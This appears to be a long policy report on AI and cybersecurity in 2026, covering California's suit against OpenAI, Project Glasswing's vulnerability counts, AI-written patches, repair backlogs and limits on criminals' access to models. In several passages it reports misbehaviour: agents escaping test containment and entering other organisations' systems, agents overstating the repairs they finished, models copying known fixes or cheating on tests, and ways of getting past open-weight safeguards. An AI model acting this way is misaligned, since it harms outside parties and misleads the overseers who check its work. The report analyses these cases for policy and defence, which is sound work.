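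IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the suit's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. On this claim, the state argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

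The 80 known incidents Bonta refers to are cases in which OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. No court has ruled on either claim. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company takes misaligned behaviour seriously and has worked to understand and address it since the incident.

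The penalties might be small. California seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be at most $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people who received a misleading statement. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its business practices. The order is likely to matter more than the penalties, because it could set conditions for future tests.

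Lawsuits can address harms that lawmakers did not predict, and they reach companies that sign no accord. But they come after the damage, and they take time even when officials act quickly. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, reports that 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records on 3 August, less than a month after the attack. California filed its suit three and a half months later, and a judgment could take years. Until then, other developers will not know what the law expects of their own testing.

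A company that publishes detailed safety promises is easier to accuse of making misleading statements than one that promises nothing, because a court can compare its promises with its conduct. The White House accord could become partly enforceable in this way if a signatory told customers that it met the commitments when it did not. This legal risk could also make companies more cautious about what they publish. A legal duty to disclose certain facts would remove the advantage of staying silent.

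### Which duties to make compulsory

A duty is a good candidate for law if neglecting it mainly harms other people, and if inspectors can check compliance but buyers cannot. It should also be likely to still make sense in ten years.

A duty to report passes all of these tests. Companies should have to tell a public body when attackers exploit a flaw in their product, or when an AI agent enters a system without permission. Cloud companies should also have to tell customers about flaws that exposed their data, even after fixing them. Few small hospitals can obtain this commitment by contract. Reports cost little compared with redesigning a product, and breach notification has at least some measured benefit. A single form for several regulators would reduce the burden during an emergency.

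Commercial suppliers should also have to ship AI software with login turned on by default, provide security updates for a stated period and supply a current component list. An inspector can check the login requirement by installing the product, and the requirement is unlikely to become outdated. As in the Cyber Resilience Act, these duties should fall on the company that sells the product, and volunteers who publish code for free should be exempt.

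Containing dangerous tests needs a law more than any other duty here. A developer that switches off a model's safeguards to test its hacking skills endangers organisations that have no contract with it and may not know about the test. The law should require the developer to keep the agents away from outside systems, have an independent tester try to break the containment before testing starts, and monitor every run. It would apply to perhaps a dozen companies, all of which can afford it, so the objection about small firms is weak.

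Statutes should mostly avoid requiring particular technical designs. CaMeL, for example, blocks nearly all planted instructions but completes fewer tasks, and a better design may replace it within a year. Filters, confidential computing and the rewriting of old code in memory-safe languages raise similar problems. Standards bodies can revise their advice more quickly than legislatures can amend a statute, and a law can accept the current standard as one way to comply. The standard has to exist before the duty begins. The EU set duties before the standards were ready, and has had to spend more than a year correcting that mistake.

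Permissions fall in between. A lawmaker cannot know whether a booking assistant needs to see one letter or a whole file, but can require the hospital to record why it granted each permission and to review those permissions regularly. This requirement could be part of the general duty to manage risk that NIS2 already imposes. An inspector who finds an assistant with access to every patient record could then ask why the hospital granted it.

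## Finding and fixing software flaws before criminals use them

A law can require suppliers to provide updates, but a flaw remains open to attack until someone finds it, writes a fix and installs it. AI models have made finding flaws much faster. People, many of them volunteers, still do most of the work of writing and installing fixes, and they fell far behind during 2026.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

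Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source library of encryption code. It checks certificates, the digital documents that prove a website belongs to the organisation it names. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in this check and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates. A criminal could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

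A model's finding is only a candidate until someone validates it by reproducing the fault, checking that it is a real flaw and judging its severity. Six outside security firms do this for Anthropic, but they cannot keep up. Between early October and 2 November 2026, the number of candidates rose from more than 29,000 to 37,966, while the number the firms had reviewed rose from about 6,000 to 6,376.

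The next step is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Until then, the report can sit unread. Linus Torvalds, who founded the Linux operating system, said in May that its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws (Infosecurity Magazine).

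wolfSSL's maintainers did repair the certificate flaw. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but such an average can only include flaws that maintainers have already fixed. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

Fixing a flaw in a software library does not protect devices that still use the old version. If a hospital's infusion pump used the wolfSSL library, the pump's manufacturer would have to add the new version to its own software, test it and release an update, which the hospital would then have to install. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published patch and may be able to exploit the flaw within a few days. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show how many users have installed the patches.

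### The disputed results of Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. The company gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders cannot check the total, because the partners keep the details private until users have had time to update.

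Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its results are easier to examine. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings. Each ledger entry starts as a fingerprint computed from the finding's details, so readers can later confirm that nobody changed them. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports a separate November count of the ledger's entries by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

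| Open-source findings, 2 November 2026 | Number | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Unique ledger entries, by VulnCheck's count | 5,276 | 13.9% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 | 1.7% |
| Fixed, by VulnCheck's count | 217 | 0.57% |

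The 217 fixed flaws are 0.57% of the candidates and 4.1% of the 5,276 unique entries. Two of the magazine's percentages do not match these counts. It puts the first share below 0.5%, and it describes the 4,866 entries awaiting a fix as almost 13% of the unique entries, when they are 92% of the unique entries and 13% of all candidates.

The magazine also calls the 5,276 entries "validated", which is too strong. Garrity reached that number by removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings from the ledger's 7,349 entries. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Some of these are probably not vulnerabilities, so the share of genuine flaws that maintainers have fixed could be higher than 4.1%.

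Anthropic's count of patched flaws is nearly three times Garrity's. One reason may be that the ledger reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes, so recent fixes may not appear yet. But the gap already existed in September, for which *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives 421 flaws patched on the dashboard and 202 fixed in the ledger. By November the dashboard's figure had risen by 208 and the ledger's by only 15. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing the share of flaws that maintainers fix within 90 days of a report, because the current totals mix reports that maintainers have had for months with thousands they have just received.

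The firms confirmed 94.2% of reviewed findings as real, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. It does not cover the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed. Claude also seems to overrate severity. Among findings that both it and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

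In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do the repairs were already overloaded. Time has weakened the first reason, although it still applies to the newest reports. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported (14%). By November, they had patched 629 of 5,087 flaws of all severities (12%).

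The ledger also omits flaws that companies found and fixed in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser after testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product that uses a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 in the product's first three weeks. The combined total is over ten times the 217 in Garrity's count. Anthropic points out that these companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This suggests that the shortage of repairs depends more on who must make them than on the flaws themselves.

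The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic releases too little detail, finds "something fishy about the data", and rejects the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The complaint about detail was fair in June, and the ledger has since supplied only some of what was missing. His claim about the model is harder to accept, because the post gives no evidence for it. The 271 flaws Mozilla found with Mythos were more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. This comparison favours Mythos, though it isn't a controlled test, since the browser changed between versions and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

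### The load on open-source maintainers

Maintainers of open-source software had trouble with AI-written reports of security flaws before Glasswing began. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes inboxes full of reports that lacked detail or contained errors. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program that other software uses to transfer data. He stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless.

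By May the reports were much better, which made more work for maintainers, who can reject nonsense quickly but have to study a detailed, plausible report carefully. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, and that the pressure was affecting life at home.

In November Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects, which curl had joined, sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the final tally. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong, since the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it warned about. (An earlier count in the press covered only 34 of the reports.)

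These results are better than an 11% confirmation rate suggests, because 41 of the 45 reports identified real faults and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. But ordinary bugs take time too, and 11 were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote. Many of the bugs were theoretical faults that no user had run into. Stenberg also complains that the reports are far too long, and is considering leaving the scheme if the findings stay this trivial.

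curl is a well-run project with an experienced team, so it is not a typical case. Its experience still shows why a clear order of work matters. In October it brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix one serious flaw, along with 21 lesser ones (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). A team buried in minor reports could easily reach the serious one too late.

### Whether AI can write the patches

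If models can find flaws faster than people can fix them, it makes sense to have models write fixes too, but it is hard to tell whether a fix works. A common test runs the program on the input that used to crash it and checks that it no longer crashes. A patch can pass this test by blocking that one input without fixing the flaw.

Researchers at Northwestern University tested AI-written patches for 112 real security bugs from 84 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reports that the newest Claude model they tested, Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the tests that the maintainers had written for the real fix only about 61% of the time. One patch for the programming language PHP stopped the crash by rejecting any unusual input, including input that PHP is supposed to accept.

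The lower figure may slightly understate the model's ability. In one case, a correct patch failed only because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test file. Other errors inflated the results, since some agents copied the real fix from the web or the project's history. Telling the agent how to build and test the software raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

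The password-management company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities whose real fixes had involved changes in several places. The models worked under varied instructions, some of them deliberately wrong. 1Password excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the answer, leaving 6,080 patches. Its paper *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Clean fixes made up 31% of patches when the models received only correct guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong.

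Despite its many attempts, the study covers only six flaws, and the results varied widely between them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the two models that wrote the patches also graded them, although both graded every patch. Critics told 1Password that its settings may have held the models back. The study is reasonable evidence that models often fail at complicated repairs, but a poor guide to how they do on routine ones.

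Each attempt cost between $2.11 and $2.81, so at a 26% success rate a clean patch cost roughly $8 to $11. This excludes the work of finding the clean patch among the three or so others that came with it. If an engineer takes two hours to check each patch, each fix takes about eight hours of skilled work, which costs far more than the model.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested models in five software environments whose flaws had no public solution, so that models could not rely on remembered answers. Models scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments and lower in three, and in two of those three the average repair score was zero. The two scores measure success differently, so the size of the gap means little. The team also tried further exploits after a defending agent had stopped the first one, and at least one worked in 92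 of 524 test intervals (17.6%). These intervals include half-finished repairs, so the figure isn't a failure rate for finished patches, but it confirms that stopping one exploit is weak evidence that the flaw is fixed.

The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In 12 cases from these environments, an agent claimed a complete repair and the team had a score to compare with the claim. Nine of those repairs scored below full marks. A project that accepts AI-written patches should therefore require a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, a second attempt to break the repaired program, and approval from someone who knows the code.

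### How a backlog grows

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) treats repair as a queue. The queue stays manageable while valid reports arrive more slowly than the team can fix them. Once they arrive faster, the backlog grows every month by the difference between the two rates.

OpenSSL, another widely used encryption library, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The team's capacity to handle them is not public, but if it were 20 a month, the backlog would grow by 50 a month and reach 300 after six months. Clearing it would take another 15 months, even if no new reports arrived.

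With 60 reports waiting, a team that works in order of arrival would take three months to reach a new one, about as long as the usual 90-day disclosure window. The backlog would pass 60 in the second of the six months. From then on, finders who keep to the deadline would be publishing flaws before the team had looked at them.

If seven of the 70 monthly reports were serious and the team handled reports in order of severity, those seven would not wait long, even while the minor ones piled up. But someone has to read all 70 to find the serious ones, so Faghani's model assumes that sorting gets worse under overload and serious flaws end up behind trivial ones.

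The model also includes the spread of an intrusion from one computer to another. With the settings used, doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.657, lower than the 0.828 from dividing the network into sections, which cut the strength of its links by 60%. Doing both gave 0.623. Faghani nevertheless argues that dividing a network can reduce the damage more than faster repair does. The scores come from an invented network and are not estimates for any real organisation.

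*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds attackers who gather around an unfixed flaw and attract others. In its main model, the expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear. In its starting example, the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the repair rate exceeds the rate of new flaws by 0.20, which gives an average of 34 attacks per flaw.

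In the model, doubling the AI-driven rates on both sides raises discovery to 0.50 and spare repair capacity to 1.20. Attacker growth rises to 0.55, which is faster than discovery, so the expected number of attacks has no upper limit. The mathematics is sound, but the result assumes that only one part of attacker growth doubles. That growth is the rate at which attackers attract others (0.40 at first) minus the rate at which they finish and leave (0.25), and only the first rate is doubled. If attackers also finished and left twice as fast, their growth would be 0.30 and the expected number of attacks would stay finite. The model therefore shows only that equal improvements can leave defenders worse off.

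Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when an attacker would give up. (In a Stackelberg model one side commits first and the other responds.) The defender chooses how fast to find flaws and how fast to repair the damage after a break-in. Attack stops being worthwhile when these two rates, multiplied together, reach a threshold:

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (value of a break-in × attacker's search speed) ÷ attacker's cost

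Suppose the threshold is 12, the discovery rate 3 and the repair rate 2. The product of the two rates is 6, so attacking is still worthwhile, and the chance of a break-in in the model is 1 − √(6/12), or about 29%. Doubling either rate would deter the attacker. But if AI doubled the attacker's search speed and halved the cost, the threshold would rise to 48, and the defender would need eight times the original product.

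Majumdar and Chavan also prove that continued testing will eventually cover every attack on a system with a fixed, finite set of possible attacks. The proof requires that testers always have some chance of finding each remaining attack, that repairs work, and that later updates do not undo them. The tests of AI-written patches give reason to doubt that repairs always work. Language models also accept longer and longer inputs, so the set of possible attacks keeps growing and some attacks may remain at any given time.

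### When more discovery helps and when it harms

Finding a flaw helps if criminals would otherwise have found it and if users install the fix before criminals exploit it. But publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to criminals who might have missed it.

An invented example shows how these effects trade off. Suppose defenders find and fix 100 flaws, ten of which criminals would have found themselves and used against any machine. After the fixes appear, criminals study them and build attacks on 30 of the flaws. If 80% of machines have updated by then, the attacks work only on the other 20%, so the exposure is 30 × 0.2 = 6, compared with 10 if nobody had looked for flaws. If only half the machines have updated, the exposure is 15 and the search has done more harm than good in that period. The search breaks even when two-thirds of machines have updated. The calculation leaves out the later years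 in which everyone benefits from sounder software, as well as flaws that defenders find but never report, whose discovery helps nobody.

The hardest part to estimate is how often criminals would find the same flaws. The duplicate reports that Torvalds complains about suggest that people with the same tools find the same flaws, and criminals have access to similar tools. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. But according to Bressers (2026), in *A ledger page with numbers*, VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026 found many more published flaws than a year earlier but no growth in the number that attackers exploited. Google's count of exploited flaws, by contrast, has risen, and exploitation may take months to discover.

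Finding flaws is therefore most clearly useful when the finder owns the code and can update every copy, as a cloud company can. It is least useful when the finder sends hundreds of minor reports to volunteers whose software runs in devices that nobody updates. Finders who report to such volunteers could start with the serious flaws, remove duplicates, send no more reports than the project can handle, and keep each report short, with a tested patch.

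### Gold Eagle and the open-source coalitions

The US government launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearing house for software flaws that AI finds, in July 2026 under Executive Order 14409. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it. According to Mondaq, its tasks are to coordinate scans so that companies do not repeat one another's work, confirm flaws, merge duplicates, decide which flaws to fix first and speed up the distribution of patches. It does not replace ordinary disclosure or the reporting of attacks.

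Merging duplicates would help OpenSSL's team in the earlier example, but not enough to stop the backlog from growing. If half of the 70 monthly reports were duplicates, 35 would remain, and the backlog would still reach 90 after six months. A clearing house shortens the backlog only if it also adds people who can write and check fixes.

It also creates a store of unfixed flaws that spies would like to steal, and one of the departments in charge conducts cyberattacks itself. Companies may hesitate to take part without a written rule that every confirmed flaw goes promptly to the maintainers. They also need to check their legal position, because the 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

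Industry announced at least five similar efforts between May and July, and Infosecurity Magazine describes how they differ. IBM and Red Hat put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers behind Lightwell, which repairs the exact version of a package a paying customer uses and offers the fix to the original project. Athena, led by the software company Chainguard, pools the flaws its members find and gives the members private fixes before disclosure. The Linux Foundation's Akrites aims to provide open-source maintainers with a shared response team and a standard disclosure process. The other two are an alliance for the financial sector and one led by Nvidia.

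Chainguard said in July that Athena had already processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. Like a count of candidates, that figure doesn't show how many were fixed. Early private fixes protect the members, which include large banks, while everyone else waits. The flaw is also more likely to leak as more people learn of it. A hospital outside these groups benefits mainly when a fix reaches the public version of the software.

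Akrites and a set of grants worth $12.5 million are closest to the bottleneck because they are meant to help the people who maintain that public version. Seven technology companies funded the grants in March 2026 to help handle the flood of reports, according to the Atlantic Council. The grants amount to 0.25% of what IBM and Red Hat have committed to Lightwell.

Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's programme for using AI in cyber defence, sends security engineers to open-source projects with proposed fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that by June, with more than 30 projects taking part, maintainers had accepted 37 of the initiative's patches, and its engineers were also adding tests and security checks. The 1Password researchers use two of the initiative's patches to illustrate the limits of AI-written fixes, so maintainers still have to review what they receive.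 Policy authors should judge all of these schemes by how many correct fixes reach users and how long those fixes take.

### Automatic updates and retiring old software

Anthropic advises software makers to release fixes faster, make updates as easy as possible to install, and keep reminding users who run versions with known flaws. Automatic updates go further because they remove a step that busy people put off. In the example with 100 flaws, raising the share of updated machines from half to 80% cut the exposure from 15 to 6 without finding or fixing any more flaws.

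Automatic updates can install malware, as happened to machines that upgraded LiteLLM on the morning of its malicious release. A bad patch can also break a working system, and AI models sometimes write patches that change a program's behaviour. A hospital can let security fixes install automatically on ordinary office computers, starting with a small group and extending to the rest after a day if nothing goes wrong. It should test patches for equipment that keeps patients alive before installing them. Until then, it should limit that equipment to the few network connections it needs.

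Retiring software is the only remedy here that shortens the queue without any repairs. In Faghani's model, switching off a system removes its undiscovered flaws before anybody has to report, sort or fix them. The old booking portal described earlier is an obvious candidate. Someone would have to move its records and train staff on the replacement, which also has flaws, but the hospital would then have one system to patch instead of two.

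Rewriting an old program in a memory-safe language is less certain to help. Stenberg estimates that such a language would have prevented 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that the curl project has confirmed in 2026. One developer spent $8,600 on AI agents that converted curl to Rust in just over three weeks. The original project made about 200 bug fixes in that time, and the copy contained none of them. A rewrite needs its own maintainers for as long as people use it.

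The hospital can start by listing the programs whose makers no longer provide fixes. It should switch off those it does not need, set a replacement date for the others, and keep them off the internet until then. Contracts for new purchases should state how long the supplier will provide security updates and how the hospital can get its data out when the contract ends.

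## Limiting criminals' access to capable models

Writing fixes, installing them and replacing old programs take time. AI developers can give defenders some of that time by keeping their strongest models away from criminals. They can choose who gets a model first, block harmful requests, check customers' identities, close abusive accounts and leave attack material out of training. Each measure also burdens honest users, and most measures stop working once a model's weights are public.

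### Releasing a model to defenders first

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group before anyone else. Project Glasswing was a staged release of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted the Glasswing partners to have a head start. The 30-day early access in the US executive order works on the same principle.

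When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, it kept the model's strongest defensive capabilities for vetted members of Trusted Access for Cyber, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

Limiting access puts defenders outside these programmes at a disadvantage. A Red Hat engineer told Infosecurity Magazine that customers need access to a model such as Mythos and their own reports of flaws to use the top repair service of Lightwell, the IBM and Red Hat scheme. A small hospital is unlikely to have either. Access does not guarantee repairs. Two large US banks with access found flaws in open-source packages that they were not equipped to fix.

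Nobody appears to have measured how many crimes a staged release prevents, but tests can show which capabilities a restriction withholds. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that the evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated corporate networks. Daybreak, an OpenAI model that only trusted partners can use, completed 81% of the tasks on average, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, compared with $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. By November 2026, the restricted model had only a small advantage on these tasks, though harder tests might show a larger gap.

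### Refusing and screening requests

Developers train models to decline requests for help with attacks. They also run software on their own servers that screens requests and responses and blocks suspicious ones. The tendency to refuse is part of the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model can try to alter it. The developer keeps control of the screening software and can improve it whenever someone gets past it.

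Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple ways of getting round the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own products with a competitor's, but others have also found little resistance in Z.ai's models. The safety organisation SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Irregular had the same result with GLM-5.3, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

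Claude's perfect record covers only simple techniques. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that an attack can consist of many steps that each look harmless. Software that judges each request separately can miss the attack.

Screening also blocks honest people, because security work looks like an attack. Suppose one security request in 1,000 comes from a criminal, and the software blocks 95% of criminal requests and 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 criminal ones and 1,998 honest ones. These rates are invented, but honest users will make up most of those blocked if they outnumber criminals by enough. Hugging Face had this problem when commercial models refused to analyse the logs of the attack on it.

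In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini object more to hidden restrictions than to open refusals, which they say at least let users know to look elsewhere. All three work for Hacktron, which sells AI security testing. If a model performs worse on security tasks without users knowing, a hospital's tester could wrongly conclude from a poor search that there are no vulnerabilities. Developers can avoid this by telling users whenever a safeguard has limited an answer.

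### Identity checks and closed accounts

Before unlocking sensitive functions, a developer can ask for an identity document, a company registration or a verified payment method. These checks take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and they are hardest on independent researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them. Criminals can also avoid the checks by using a stolen API key.

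A developer can close an account if it later finds abuse. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, summarises several company threat reports from 2026. In June, Anthropic reported growing use of its models to write malware and steal credentials and data. In July, OpenAI reported disrupting a Cambodia-based network that had used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams and to impersonate police.

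According to RUSI, most of the documented criminal use involved closed models. This is partly because companies can examine activity on their own services but cannot see a model running on a criminal's computer.

RUSI's summary does not cover what criminals did after losing their accounts, and there seems to be no published figure for how many return. But the low price of Jet Night's stolen access suggests that an organised group can replace an account cheaply. Closing accounts probably works better against less organised offenders. It can also help a developer find connected accounts.

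Regulators could ask developers to report the share of closed accounts that they link to a new account within 90 days. A developer can close an honest customer's account by mistake, which could stop a hospital's booking assistant without notice, so the hospital's contract should provide for a warning and a quick appeal.

### Removing attack material from training

While preparing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training but kept general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The material had got into the data for a middle stage of training and into the reinforcement-learning tasks, in which a model practises and receives rewards. Removing such material still has some effect after a model's weights are public.

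The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The safety measures therefore removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

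The effect looks larger when an attack has several stages. If an attack needed five such tasks, and each succeeded independently at the test's rate, the chance of completing all five would fall from about 61% to 35%. An attacker who can retry failed steps would lose much less.

Filtering training data has limits, as Zhuo and colleagues explained before Moonshot's experiment. Many attacks depend on general skill at coding and reasoning about systems, which developers want to keep, and an agent with internet access can look up information missing from its training data. An attacker with enough expertise can also train the model further. Britain's NCSC has observed Russian groups adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

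Filtering takes the same skills away from honest users. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect older software that gets little attention. The company also promises only to withhold weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that limit rises whenever someone releases a stronger model.

### Open-weight models and resellers

Criminals can avoid a developer's restrictions by using an open-weight model or buying access from an illegal reseller, and those who run agentic offensive frameworks such as ARTEX often do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC finds that these frameworks mostly exploit leaked or default passwords, weak interfaces between programs and configuration mistakes. Such attacks rarely need the strongest model, so restricting access to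 that model does little to prevent them.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor everyone who uses the model, ban users or withdraw it. The model's trained refusals remain, but people with the weights can often remove them. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals in a version of GLM-5.3, which could still do most normal tasks.

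Restricting a closed model protects defenders only until an open-weight model can do the same things. Testers estimate the lag between open-weight and closed models by matching an open-weight model to an earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the months between their releases. Barry uses this method with an index of cyber tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The estimates vary with the type of task.

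| Test | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Irregular's 13 attack scenarios | GLM-5.3 | 8 months |
| ExploitBench, as run by Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | 4–5 months |

The last two figures come from comparing release dates. GLM-5.3 was released in August 2026 and completed three of Irregular's scenarios, progress that Irregular first saw in closed models from December 2025. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

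### What determines the length of the lead

Open-weight developers can lengthen the lead by delaying release, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. They can also shorten it by copying other models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a US official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and links the accusation to the model's weak results on exploits. One possible explanation is that a copy cannot learn skills that the original's safeguards keep out of its answers. If so, screening requests delays rival models as well as individual criminals, but the accusation remains unproved.

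The hardware needed to run capable models slows some attackers. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, an advocate of open models. On a general index of ability, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it uses at least 64 AI chips.

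However, a criminal can use a model without owning those chips. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, against about $85 with the comparable closed models. Stolen cloud accounts cost the thief even less. Hardware is therefore mainly an obstacle for attackers who want to run the largest models privately.

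The lead can also shrink without a new model. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that the largest differences in Semgrep's tests came from the software around a model, which directs it to the code worth examining. Better software of this kind could bring an older open-weight model closer in performance to a restricted one.

Whether the lead is long enough depends on how quickly defenders make repairs. Suppose a vetted team finds a flaw on the first day of a six-month lead. If checking the finding takes one month, repairing the library three, and releasing the device maker's own update two more, hospitals receive the update on the day the lead ends and still have to install it. Late repairs are also riskier now that attackers can use open-weight models to study patches. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox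 fixes into working exploits, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

### The dispute over restriction

Fasano and colleagues argue that limited release gave defenders time to act before criminals had similar models. AISI also treats this lag as time to prepare, and warns that publishing a highly capable model creates an irreversible risk. SaferAI's director says developers should not release dangerous capabilities at all.

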